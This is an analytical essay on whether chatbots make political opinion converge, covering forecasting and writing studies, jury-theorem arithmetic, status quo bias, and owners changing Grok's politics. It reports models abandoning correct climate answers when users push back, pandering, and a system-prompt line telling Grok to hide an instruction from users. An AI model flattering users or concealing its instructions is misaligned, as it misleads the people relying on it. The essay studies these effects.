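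The result is also compatible with some effect. The study had 23 per cent power to detect an effect of the size it observed, so if AI had pulled the crowd by 2.3 per cent, a study this small would have missed it about three times in four. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but by the usual formula that would raise the power only to about 46 per cent. Reaching the customary 80 per cent would take roughly 1,300 questions.

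The 2.3 per cent corresponds to the share of people who use AI multiplied by their pull weight. If the pull weight is 0.2, the product is 1.6 per cent when 8 per cent of people use AI and 10 per cent when half do. The forecasting result can't distinguish 1.6 per cent from zero, and it is some evidence against 10 per cent, at least for this group in early 2023.

The result does not safely generalise to voters. Metaculus users have good reason to ignore a chatbot, because the crowd was more accurate than the best model on Spiro's questions. Its Brier score (an average squared error, so lower is better) was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the model. The crowd forecast is also a kind of median, which a few people copying ChatGPT would hardly shift. And the forecasts used to represent AI's position came from models that nobody could have consulted in February 2023.

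Spiro found no change in the variance of the crowd forecasts either, but this isn't evidence against homogenisation. Each question has only one crowd forecast, so the test compares how widely forecasts varied between questions. Individual forecasters could have come to agree much more closely on every question without changing the result.

The third study compared the crowd's biases with the models' across five subjects, including technology and health. Before ChatGPT's release, the crowd overestimated the same kinds of events as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87. Afterwards the correlation was −0.28. On technology, the crowd's bias had been almost identical to the models' (0.250 and 0.249) and then turned slightly negative. Forecasters may have noticed AI's overconfidence and corrected for it. But each correlation is based on only five points, only 60 of the questions came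 from the later period, and a statistical test showed that a change this large could easily be due to chance.

The earlier resemblance is shaky, but Spiro takes it to mean that the models learned their biases from people. If so, agreement between the public and chatbots proves nothing about the chatbots' influence, because people may have held the same views before chatbots existed. Any study of convergence therefore needs data on what people thought beforehand.

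### Do similar essays mean similar beliefs?

The clearest evidence that AI makes people more alike comes from their writing. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) had people write short argumentative and creative essays alone, with one AI assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. Another model extracted each essay's main points, and software measured how similar these were across writers. Among the 247 people who produced usable essays, average similarity was 0.735 for those who wrote alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two.

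The narrowing with one assistant was statistically significant but small. Adding a second assistant seems to have removed it, but the difference between one assistant and two fell just short of significance. The two assistants also used different companies' models and had different instructions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the instructions.

The effects are much larger when AI rewrites a whole text. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities and the American electoral college, each under three instructions. GPT-5 then scored the results. The variance in how well the essays held together fell by 68 to 78 per cent. When the instruction was simply to improve the essay, the weakest third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale and the strongest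 third from 3.49 to 4.12, which narrowed the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05.

The essays varied more, however, in how many viewpoints they considered. Their depth of argument became more uniform when the model was asked to improve or freely rewrite them, but its variance rose by 89 per cent when the model was asked to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments. A user's request can therefore matter as much as the model. No students took part, though, and counting viewpoints doesn't show whether the essays considered the same ones.

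Neither experiment measured what anyone believed. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) came closer to doing so in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political propositions, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used the writer's rating, reasons or paragraph to produce another paragraph, which the writer could edit until it expressed their view. About 10,000 readers judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had produced.

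When AI had helped, readers rated writers' opinions 4.5 points more extreme and the writers themselves 7.8 points more confident, on a 100-point scale. But the AI-assisted writers also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities readers judged. Writers who sounded hesitant on their own gained a lot of apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained little.

Each pair of paragraphs came from the same person in the same session, so the text had changed without any sign that the opinion had. A researcher who tracked public opinion through what people post could therefore see rising extremism where nobody had changed their mind, or mistake a shared style for agreement. This is another reason to be cautious about the Reddit study and the WildChat records of what users typed to ChatGPT.

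People can still come to believe what AI writes for them. Writers left the AI's paragraph unedited 77 per cent of the time and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own did. They may have been right, since many people struggle to put a view into words. Or they may have been adopting the AI's slightly different version of their view, as users of slanted writing assistants apparently did. In a follow-up, Röttger and colleagues found that the more AI-written text distorted the writer's views and character, the more it persuaded readers.

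Telling writers that AI tends to make their opinions seem more extreme didn't lead them to edit more, and instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration.

### A long trial of everyday use

The most direct test would be to give a chatbot to randomly chosen people who don't have one, let them use it as they like for many months, and see whether their opinions had become more alike than those of people who went without. No such trial appears to have reported results by late 2026.

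*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 adults in three groups. One group would get no chatbot, one an ordinary chatbot, and one a chatbot instructed to present several perspectives and separate facts from values. Researchers would survey everyone at the start, after three months and after six, and would record the topics people asked about without storing the conversations. If people using the ordinary chatbot ended up with more extreme views than those using the balanced one, sycophancy would be the likely cause.

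Other long experiments show that this can be done. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks as they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with an assistant like ChatGPT. They studied outcomes such as emotional dependence, not politics. People were randomly given different versions of the assistant, which made no overall difference, but those who chose to use it more fared worse. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Merely comparing the political opinions of heavy and light users would leave the same uncertainty about cause.

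Political experiments have lasted even longer. Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025), in *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, exposed people in Türkiye to online news from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more of the outlets assigned to them, and there were signs that their views became more moderate. Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2025) describe large field experiments with an AI news app that lets readers change how complex or opinionated an article is without changing the event it covers. Most readers wanted more facts and less opinion, and this preference persisted. The app records what people choose to read, and surveying their opinions as well would make it a test of influence.

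The main obstacle to a trial of chatbots' effect on opinion is that nobody can stop people in the comparison group from starting to use them. If half of that group did, the difference between the groups would shrink by half, and the trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

### How many people would it take?

Detecting a change in spread takes more people than most of these studies had. If opinions follow a bell curve, the sampling error of a standard deviation measured in *n* people is about the standard deviation divided by √(2*n*). Comparing two groups of *n* people gives the proportional difference between their standard deviations an error of about 1/√*n*. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the fall has to be 2.8 times that error. Therefore:

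people per group ≈ (2.8 / proportional fall)²

| Fall in standard deviation | Where a fall of this size could arise | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | A population in which 8% use AI, with a pull weight of 0.2 | 40,000 |
| 2% | | 19,600 |
| 5% | A trial in which the whole treated group uses AI, with a pull weight of 0.05 | 3,100 |
| 9% | A population in which half use AI, with a pull weight of 0.2 | 970 |
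| 10% | | 780 |

With 200 to 300 people in each group, the proposed six-month trial could reliably detect a fall only if it were at least about 16 to 20 per cent. Everyday use would cause a fall that large only if it were about as influential months later as deliberate persuasion is straight after a conversation. A null result would therefore be very weak evidence against homogenisation.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes. If they also survey everyone beforehand, and people's answers before and after correlate at 0.8, detecting the 2 per cent fall takes about 11,600 people per group. Asking each person about several unrelated issues reduces the number further. If opinions were spread evenly across the scale instead of peaking in the middle, researchers would need only about 40 per cent as many people as the table gives.

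A change in spread may also be easier to detect than a change in the average. In the earlier example where half the population uses an AI at 40, the average falls by 1 point, or 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that fall would take about 9,800 people per group, ten times as many as detecting the 9 per cent fall in spread. Two ordinary polls of 1,000 people each could detect the narrowing and miss the shift in the average. Pollsters usually publish averages and percentages, so the narrowing could go unreported even though their data would show it.

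### Launches, panels and audits

A large survey repeated every year could show that opinion had narrowed, but not why, because elections, wars and recessions also change how far people disagree. To link a narrowing to AI, researchers would need to compare groups that differed in whether or when they were exposed to it.

Product launches sometimes provide a comparison group. If a search company introduces AI summaries in some regions months before others, researchers can check whether opinions narrow first in the early regions. The comparison works only if the company didn't choose those regions for reasons related to politics, and if people elsewhere can't easily get the product before it launches there. ChatGPT's launch provided no such group on r/politics, because there was no set of users whom it reached later, so Wang and colleagues had to compare one year with another.

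Panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions repeatedly, offer more detail if participants also agree to share records of their chatbot use. Researchers could then see whether someone who asked a chatbot about rent control in March had changed their view by May. The Princeton team's browser extension shows that some users will agree to share such records. But people tend to ask about a subject when they are already reconsidering it, so some would have changed their minds without a chatbot. Comparing each person's views on subjects they did and didn't ask about would account for differences between people, but not for the doubts a person already had about the subjects they chose to ask about.

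Repeated audits record what chatbots were telling people at the time. An MIT study gathered 16 million chatbot answers about the 2024 American presidential race and found that the traits models associated with each candidate shifted during the campaign (Fortune, 2025). Such audits don't measure influence, but a sudden change in a chatbot's answers creates a natural experiment that users didn't choose to take part in.

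Suppose an update moves one company's chatbot to the right on rent control while rival chatbots stay the same. If its regular users then move right, but users of other chatbots and people who use none do not, the update is the most likely reason. If the regular users' views also become more alike, the panel data will show homogenisation as it happened. The developer could make the test more reliable by releasing the update to a random half of its users first.

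## Would convergence harm a society or help it?

Convergence could harm or help a society, depending mainly on whether the shared source is right more often than the public would have been without it. On questions of fact, if enough people copy a chatbot, its answers can replace the majority's own judgement, which does harm unless most people held a misconception to begin with. Many political questions have no agreed right answer, and on those the more likely harms are that people consider fewer ideas and that chatbots' answers favour existing policy.

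### How a crowd outperforms its members

The main mathematical argument for independent opinion is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, and that chance is above one half. Their errors are independent, so one member's mistake doesn't make another's any more likely. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises towards certainty as the group grows.

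If each member of a group is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 101. If each member is right only 51 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 10,001 is still right about 98 per cent of the time. Individual mistakes mostly cancel out, so the members' slight shared tendency towards the truth usually determines the majority's answer.

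The theorem also works in reverse. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), an analysis of how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts, shows that when the members of a group do worse than chance, the majority becomes more likely to be wrong as the group grows. If 51 per cent of a large public would get a question wrong, adding voters makes the wrong result more likely.

### What happens when people copy the same adviser

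Real voters' errors are not independent. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes a standard way to model this by adding an "opinion leader" who has a view but no vote. Each voter copies the leader with probability π and otherwise uses their own judgement. The leader can represent a popular chatbot, or several chatbots that make the same mistakes.

Suppose voters would each be right 60 per cent of the time on their own, but 20 per cent of them copy the same AI instead. If the AI is right, about 68 per cent of votes will be correct (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6). If it is wrong, about 48 per cent will be correct (0.8 × 0.6), and the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong too. The AI's answer therefore determines the result, even though 80 per cent of voters still think for themselves.

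In a large electorate, the AI gains this power once π exceeds 1 − 1/(2*p*). Karge gives a more general condition that is equivalent to this one for two-way votes.

| Voters who would be right on their own | Share who must copy the AI before its errors decide the result |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |

Below the threshold, the independent voters outvote the AI's mistakes and the theorem's conclusion still holds. Aksu reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, showing that shared causes of error keep a majority's error rate above some minimum, however large the group, if and only if they can push the group's accuracy below chance.

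Present use probably falls short of most of these thresholds. If the 8 per cent of Americans who ask chatbots about elections put a factual question to one, and a fifth of them adopted its answer, π would be 1.6 per cent. The AI's errors could then change the majority's answer only where between 50 and 51 per cent of people would otherwise have been right. If half the population asked, π would be 10 per cent, and that range would widen to between 50 and about 56 per cent. Closely divided questions are therefore the vulnerable ones, and they often decide elections.

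### The effective number of judgements

A simpler measure of lost independence is the effective number of judgements. If *n* people estimate a quantity, and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is as reliable as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A thousand voters whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to about ten independent voters. Adding more voters barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed one divided by the correlation, so a hundred million voters with the same correlation are also equivalent to about ten. The three models in the forecasting study, whose errors correlated at 0.77, are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models, although that correlation probably overstates how alike they are.

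The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates, but it can overstate or understate the accuracy of a majority vote. Karge shows that if the opinion leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². A correlation of 0.1 therefore means that about 32 per cent of people copy the leader. If everyone, including the leader, is right 60 per cent of the time, that is well past the threshold, and the majority of a thousand voters is no more likely to be right than a single voter. The formula treats those thousand as equivalent to about ten independent voters, whose majority would be right about three-quarters of the time. At a correlation of 0.01, only 10 per cent copy the leader. The formula then treats a huge electorate as equivalent to a hundred independent voters, but its majority is still almost certain to be right.

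People may not notice that their sources are correlated. Suppose someone asks three chatbots whether a tariff will raise prices, and all three say yes. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 93 per cent of the time. If their errors correlate at 0.77, the figure under the opinion leader model is about 73 per cent, hardly better than the 70 per cent from asking one. The user sees the same three answers in both cases. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as if they were independent.

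Sasahara and colleagues also calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, but at least two advisers take each side 61 per cent of the time. Visible disagreement is therefore normal in a group that reliably finds the truth. If a public stopped disagreeing about matters of fact, people might have become better informed, or they might have started copying the same source.

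### Questions without a right answer

The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether immigration lowers the wages of low-paid workers has one, even if economists find it hard to settle, but how much a country should sacrifice for migrants' safety does not, or at least people have no agreed way to check it. Karge distinguishes voting as a fair procedure from voting to discover a truth, and the theorem applies only to the second. If a whole population came to care more about migrants' safety, the effective number of judgements couldn't help us assess that change, because there would be no errors to correlate.

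Most policy disputes involve questions of both fact and value, so the theorem still matters to them. Two people may both want poorer families to be better off but disagree about a minimum wage because one expects it to destroy jobs. If voters shared a mistaken belief about its effect on jobs, many would vote against their own aims.

Convergence can also damage fairness. A farmer and a nurse might each ask a chatbot about a water bill and get the same five considerations, none of them about irrigation. The omission matters little to the nurse, but the farmer may vote for something that harms him. The result will then misrepresent what the voters needed, even though neither the farmer nor the nurse believes anything false about the bill. A more accurate answer of the same length might still leave out irrigation.

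The theorem is also limited because it starts from opinions people have already formed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that AI engineers tend to favour efficient ways to combine beliefs that people already hold. But people often work out what they want from politics by arguing with neighbours, colleagues or members of the same party. Private conversations with a chatbot could replace some of those arguments even if opinions remained as varied as before.

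### Different ways of thinking about a problem

A group may also need members who approach a problem differently, which is a stronger requirement than independent errors. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) argue this in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, a review of research from linguistics, psychology and computer science. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found in 2004 that groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups made up of the most able individuals. The most able people tend to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places, and someone with a different method can carry on from there.

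Chatbots could reduce this variety even while improving each person's work. In experiments that Sourati and colleagues review, people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, than people who worked alone, but their ideas were more alike. The least creative writers gained most, and each had good reason to use the tool even though it made the group's work less varied.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to politics. Much of the evidence in the review concerns writing style and creative tasks, and the narrowing of argumentative essays described earlier was small. Hong and Page also assume that the group can recognise a better solution when somebody finds one. This is harder in politics than in bridge design, because political opponents often disagree about what would count as success.

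Sourati and colleagues accept that variety has drawbacks. People who share few assumptions find it harder to communicate and coordinate, so some standardisation may help. If there is a best amount of variety, the effect of convergence depends on whether a society starts with more or less than that. A country whose parties can't agree on who won an election might gain from a little convergence, while one where every newspaper already expresses the same views would probably lose.

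### Views that start with a minority

Moral and political progress often begins with opinions that most people reject. In 1961 the head of the American network CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists who challenged racial segregation on buses. A few years later, Smith could have said the same things on air without trouble, because public opinion had changed. A chatbot trained on the mainstream opinion of 1961 would presumably have treated his view as one-sided. Belshaw similarly suggests in *The more we embed today's norms into these systems* that an AI trained on Victorian texts might have discouraged Darwin from publishing.

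Convergence thins out extreme opinions much faster than moderate ones. In the earlier example, where half a population uses an AI at 40 with a pull weight of 0.2, the spread of opinion falls by about 9 per cent. If opinions follow a bell curve, the share of people above 90 on the 100-point scale falls from 5.5 to 3.6 per cent. A movement that depends on this committed core would lose about a third of it, while the average opinion moved by one point.

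Sasahara and colleagues cite research showing that a consistent minority can influence a majority, and that its influence depends partly on how many sources share its position. Even one dissenter can make it much easier for others to resist an otherwise unanimous group.

An obvious objection is that most fringe opinions never become the consensus. By the same arithmetic, a third fewer people would hold extreme views that deserve to disappear, and the Financial Times analysis found that chatbots almost never supported conspiracy theories. John Stuart Mill's answer, which Sourati and colleagues quote, was that people can approach full knowledge of a subject only by hearing every variety of opinion about it. That is a good argument for making sure unpopular views are heard, but a weaker one for wanting any particular number of people to hold them. A chatbot that explained an unpopular view well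 to anyone who asked could serve Mill's purpose better than a newspaper that ignored it.

### The hope for a shared reality

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, thinks chatbots could repair some of the damage that social media has done. He divides communication technologies into those that push people's views of reality apart and those that bring them together. The printing press pushed them apart in sixteenth-century Europe by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare texts and notice contradictions between them. Social media does so by showing each user a different selection of facts. Matthews puts chatbots in the other group because they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user gives them context.

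Matthews's main example is the death of Renee Good, whom an American immigration agent shot while she was driving in Minneapolis. On X, people who disagreed about what the video showed asked Grok to settle it. Grok's owner is a prominent figure on the right, but Grok answered that Good had not been trying to run the agent over, which contradicted much of the right and angered many conservatives on X. He reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers.

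People who agree about what a video shows can still disagree about immigration. Matthews hopes for agreement on facts, which would leave as much room for disagreement about values as before. A society might well want its citizens' beliefs to converge on facts but not on values. But chatbots' answers mix the two. Grok's replies to users also included the claim that the agent was not justified in using lethal force, which depends on a legal and moral standard as well as on the video.

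The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media helped populists by exposing voters to opinions from outside the elite and making it easier to organise around them, as Hvylya's *Anti-social media* reports. He thinks chatbots "technocratise" information, moving opinion back towards expert consensus. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* describes how Williams compares chatbots to institutions that Walter Lippmann proposed about a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too large for citizens to understand from their own experience, and wanted these institutions to gather facts scientifically and explain them to the public and to officials. Commercial chatbots do something similar, though the companies that build them answer to customers and investors.

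Experts' influence through chatbots may be weakest on the people who disagree with experts. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* describes tests by UNESCO and University College London. The models answered close to 90 per cent of climate questions correctly, but when a user mildly disagreed, they abandoned the correct answer eight times out of ten. Someone who voices doubt about the scientific consensus may therefore have that doubt confirmed. The simulated users in *AI Pandering* got similar treatment. Matthews admits that sycophancy worries him most, although he suspects that its severe forms affect only a minority of users and that fear of lawsuits will push companies to reduce it.

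Expertise also reaches people unevenly. In the UNESCO tests the models' accuracy was 88.6 per cent in English and 78.3 per cent in Swahili.

Chatbots might also make opponents dislike each other less, which would be valuable even if nobody changed their mind about policy. The American election study offers some support, since its chatbots made voters feel warmer towards the candidate they opposed, but those chatbots had been instructed to persuade people. Comments on r/politics became less hostile after ChatGPT's launch, though the end of the midterm campaign could explain that.

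### When accuracy is worth more than independence

Small groups have the most to gain from copying a good adviser. Suppose an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, roughly the models' score on climate facts, and people on their own are right 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 11 independent people is right about 75 per cent of the time, so they would do better to copy the AI. With 101 people, the vote is right about 98 per cent of the time, and copying the AI would make the group less accurate. The break-even point is about 40 people.

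A national electorate is far larger than that, so independent voters who are usually right have nothing to gain from copying an AI. But sometimes most people share a misconception. The table shows how often the majority of a very large electorate would be right on two kinds of question, depending on the share of voters who copied the same AI.

| Voters right on their own | Nobody copies | 5% copy | 20% copy |
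|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Almost always | Almost always | 90% of the time |
| 45% | Almost never | Almost never | 90% of the time |

In the top row, a fifth of the votes are copied from the AI, which is more accurate than the voters, so the chance that any one vote is right rises from 60 to 66 per cent. The majority nevertheless becomes less reliable, because the AI is wrong on a tenth of the questions and the copied votes then make the majority wrong too. The correlation between two votes that causes this is only about 0.016, small enough for a survey to miss.

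In the bottom row, the majority would be wrong without the AI, and the AI corrects it nine times out of ten. If every question belonged to one of these two rows, a society would gain from the AI whenever the majority would have been wrong on more than 10 per cent of them. More generally, once enough people copy an AI, a society gains if the AI is wrong less often than the majority would have been. We can learn little about either error rate from the accuracy of a typical voter.

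The AI's accuracy varies a great deal with the type of question. In the UNESCO tests, the models were right only 75 per cent of the time about whether new evidence supported or contradicted established science. When the researchers asked how well different climate policies work together, the models scored 33.8 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. People who learned the causes of warming from a chatbot would probably be better informed. But if they also relied on it for the right combination of carbon taxes and subsidies, they would all be replacing their own judgement with the same guess.

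Williams concedes that expert opinion is often biased and wrong, and that chatbots may reduce the variety of what people believe. An AI that learned from experts would tend to repeat their mistakes. Citizens who drew on their own experience might otherwise have been a useful check on those mistakes, and their scepticism would be most valuable when chatbots all confidently contradicted it.

### Why the centre is not neutral

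Williams and Matthews describe chatbots as pulling people towards something reasonable and moderate, but what counts as moderate depends on where and when someone asks. Sourati and colleagues argue that language models converge on a centre shaped by English-speaking, wealthy and highly educated people. In one study they cite, researchers gave GPT-3.5 values questionnaires 1,000 times, on settings that maximised the variety of its answers. The answers still varied much less than people's do, and they most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised and rich democracies. Moving towards that centre would bring someone in Lagos or Jakarta closer to the habits of another part of the world.

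Chatbots also favour existing policies. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (*Environmental Research Communications*, 2026). ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes one pair of prompts. A political staffer asks whether to pause wind turbines during bird migration, which would reduce the turbines' emissions savings by 1 per cent, and the chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

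The researchers built 24 such scenarios, in which cutting emissions conflicted with animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and presented each version once as a new policy and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 answers, six chatbots supported a policy about 70 per cent of the time when it already existed and about 34 per cent when it was new. Differences between chatbots explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation in the answers, so rival products share this preference for existing policies. Two newer models showed it too.

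Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that the chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the status quo. That figure is an odds ratio. In terms of probability, the chatbots were about twice as likely to do so, which is still a very large effect for a change of wording that leaves the costs and benefits the same.

Part of the models' status quo bias may be a preference for the word "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes experiments in which models tended to answer "no" even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". In the turbine example, "no" preserves the existing arrangement in both versions. A user would get the same conservative advice whichever explanation is right, but a developer would need to know which one to fix. In the same experiments, models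 were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing in moral dilemmas, even when acting might have helped more people. This suggests that chatbots would add to people's own status quo bias as well as reflect it.

Caution about change is often wise, because the side effects of an untried policy are harder to predict than those of a familiar one. Wynes and his colleagues do not recommend removing the chatbots' bias toward existing policies altogether. They worry about it in climate policy because the existing arrangements produce high emissions, but the chatbots defended existing policies that helped the climate as well as those that harmed it.

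Status quo bias would therefore narrow opinion within each country around its own laws, while leaving countries as far apart as before. Chatbots would tend to pull people towards keeping a carbon tax in a country that has one, and towards doing without one in a country that doesn't. An audit that tested only for left or right bias could miss this, since the reformers who lost support would be on the left in some countries and on the right in others.

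### Was opinion independent before chatbots?

Convergence would do less harm if people's opinions were never independent, and for much of the twentieth century they clearly weren't. In the mid-1960s, according to Charles Ponce de Leon's history of television news, which Matthews quotes, 90 per cent of the American televisions in use at dinner time were showing one of three network news programmes. Ten years later the figure was still 75 per cent. The networks had little reason to differ and relied heavily on official sources, and they gave viewers the impression that everybody important held views within a narrow range.

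That shared picture had benefits, and Matthews thinks it is why the country listened when the newsreader Walter Cronkite turned against the Vietnam War. It also had a slant, as Howard K. Smith discovered. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* adds that people easily overstate how much agreement there was. Americans watched the same three programmes through the 1960s and still fought bitterly over civil rights and the war, so getting news from the same source does not guarantee that people will agree.

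The same rise in correlation reduces the effective number of judgements much less if people's errors are already correlated. If a million people's errors were independent, a new influence that made them correlate at 0.05 would reduce the effective number from a million to 20. If their errors already correlated at 0.1 because they watched the same news, and chatbots raised that to 0.15, the number would fall from 10 to about 7.

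A new source can even increase independence. Suppose everyone copied a single broadcaster often enough to make their errors correlate at 0.1, and half then switched to an AI that made different mistakes. The average correlation would halve and the effective number would double to 20. But a model trained on decades of news reports and commentary may well repeat the broadcasters' errors, in which case the switch would change very little.

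Chatbots can also leave people with less thinking to do than television did. Sourati and colleagues point out that each person has to absorb and apply the knowledge they get from schools, books and search engines, and adapts it to their own experience in the process. Two viewers of the same news bulletin in 1965 still had to work out for themselves what it meant for their vote. A chatbot can do that part too, so two people who ask it the same question may come away with the same facts, argument and conclusion.

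## Could the change become permanent?

Ordinary chatbot use probably can't make a change in political belief permanent by itself, because people have many ways to undo it and most of those would have to fail at once. Owners and governments can already alter what chatbots say about politics, and some used or extended that power in 2025 and 2026. Their efforts were often clumsy, and opponents noticed them quickly. Subtler influence on people who also rely on AI to check what they hear would be harder to correct.

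### What permanence adds

A shared mistake can do serious harm within five years, but the harm becomes civilisational only if the mistake also damages people's ability to find and correct it.

The yearly chance of correction therefore matters more than the size of the original shift. If a mistaken consensus has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, it has about an even chance of ending within seven years and only a 4 per cent chance of lasting thirty. At 1 per cent a year, it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting thirty years.

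Suppose voters, journalists, rival companies and AI developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of ending the mistake in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 34 per cent. Silencing the journalists lowers that only to 27 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent would require almost completely disabling all four groups. The dangerous developments are those that weaken several kinds of correction together.

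### Routes that nobody has to intend

A market with few providers is one such development, because a shared error then reaches almost everyone and an early lead can be hard to overturn. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) uses railways to show how such a lead can last. American railways had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make one of them the standard. Once companies have laid their track, changing it is expensive, so the winning gauge is hard to replace whether or not it was the best design.

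The comparison is loose, because a railway needs the same gauge as its neighbours, while a person can change chatbots without consulting anyone. Switching is harder for organisations. The General Services Administration, which buys for American federal agencies, drafted contract terms in *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) that would make suppliers let agencies export their conversation histories and files in open formats. Even when switching is easy, it corrects an error only if the new product doesn't make the same one.

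Depending on AI to check claims would weaken both voters and journalists. Brookings cites research in which people were less likely to click on links when a search gave them an AI summary, so they had less chance to notice where the summary differed from its sources. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, developers also train statistical models to do well on average, at the expense of rare or new situations, and a model may give no sign that it has reached one. Evidence that overturns an accepted view is usually both rare and new. Web search helps, but only if somebody has published the evidence and the model gives it enough weight.

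Chatbots might also weaken the institutions that compete with them. If readers stop visiting news sites, some sites will close, and fewer reporters will be left to contradict a chatbot. Even if a company replaced a faulty model within a day, newsrooms would need years to rebuild their contacts and reputations. This is mostly a future risk, since most people still use chatbots alongside other sources.

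### An owner who changes the answers

Elon Musk's chatbot Grok is the best-documented case of an owner trying to change a model's politics, which were at first quite different from his own. In November 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Grok whether Donald Trump or Kamala Harris would make the better president, and it chose Harris. According to Tangermann's *Sam Altman Points Out That Elon Musk's "Anti-Woke" Grok AI Seems to…*, Musk replied within two hours by highlighting screenshots in which Grok declined to choose.

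In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that named low birth rates instead. Brookings also describes a *New York Times* comparison of Grok's May and July versions, in which the answers moved right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy.

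That month xAI, which makes Grok, also changed the chatbot's published system prompt. MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster*, a hostile opinion piece, quotes an instruction to treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased, followed by "No need to repeat this to the user." Within days Grok had made antisemitic claims about Hollywood and praised Hitler. The piece concedes that Grok's answers vary too much for anyone to trace a given answer to a specific instruction.

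This kind of control is fast but inaccurate. When Brookings tested Grok after the July changes, one political quiz showed a clear move to the right, while another classed it as an "establishment liberal". On election day in November 2025, conservatives complained that Grok was recommending Democrats. *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025), an article on the conservative site PJ Media, reports that Grok did not name a candidate in Virginia when asked, but did recommend a redistricting measure backed by California's Democratic governor.

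Early in 2026 Musk promoted a new version of Grok as the only AI that didn't equivocate when asked whether America is on stolen land, according to Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. Grok had answered no. Dagens' *Elon Musk boasts Grok denies US was built on stolen land* reports that, when asked separately, Grok said many historians and legal scholars describe the taking of much of the land as theft, coercion or treaty violation. By October 2026 Grok mostly chose Republicans in the Convovo test when it could search the web. Its answers have moved a long way towards Musk's politics in two years, but outsiders can't tell how much of this xAI intended.

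Other developers make political choices too. Google's Gemini once produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis and of America's founders. Brookings suggests that Gemini's training may have overcorrected for racial bias. Critics caught this error, which embarrassed the left, and Grok's, which embarrassed the right, because the results were so strange.

The owner of an AI product can rewrite its answers overnight, so those answers are not locked in. But the owner's power to rewrite them could last, and so could the trust of users who got used to relying on the product before it changed.

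### A government as customer

In the United States, the pressure has come mainly through purchasing. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (23 July 2025) requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet this requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, so the order allows some slant as long as it is visible.

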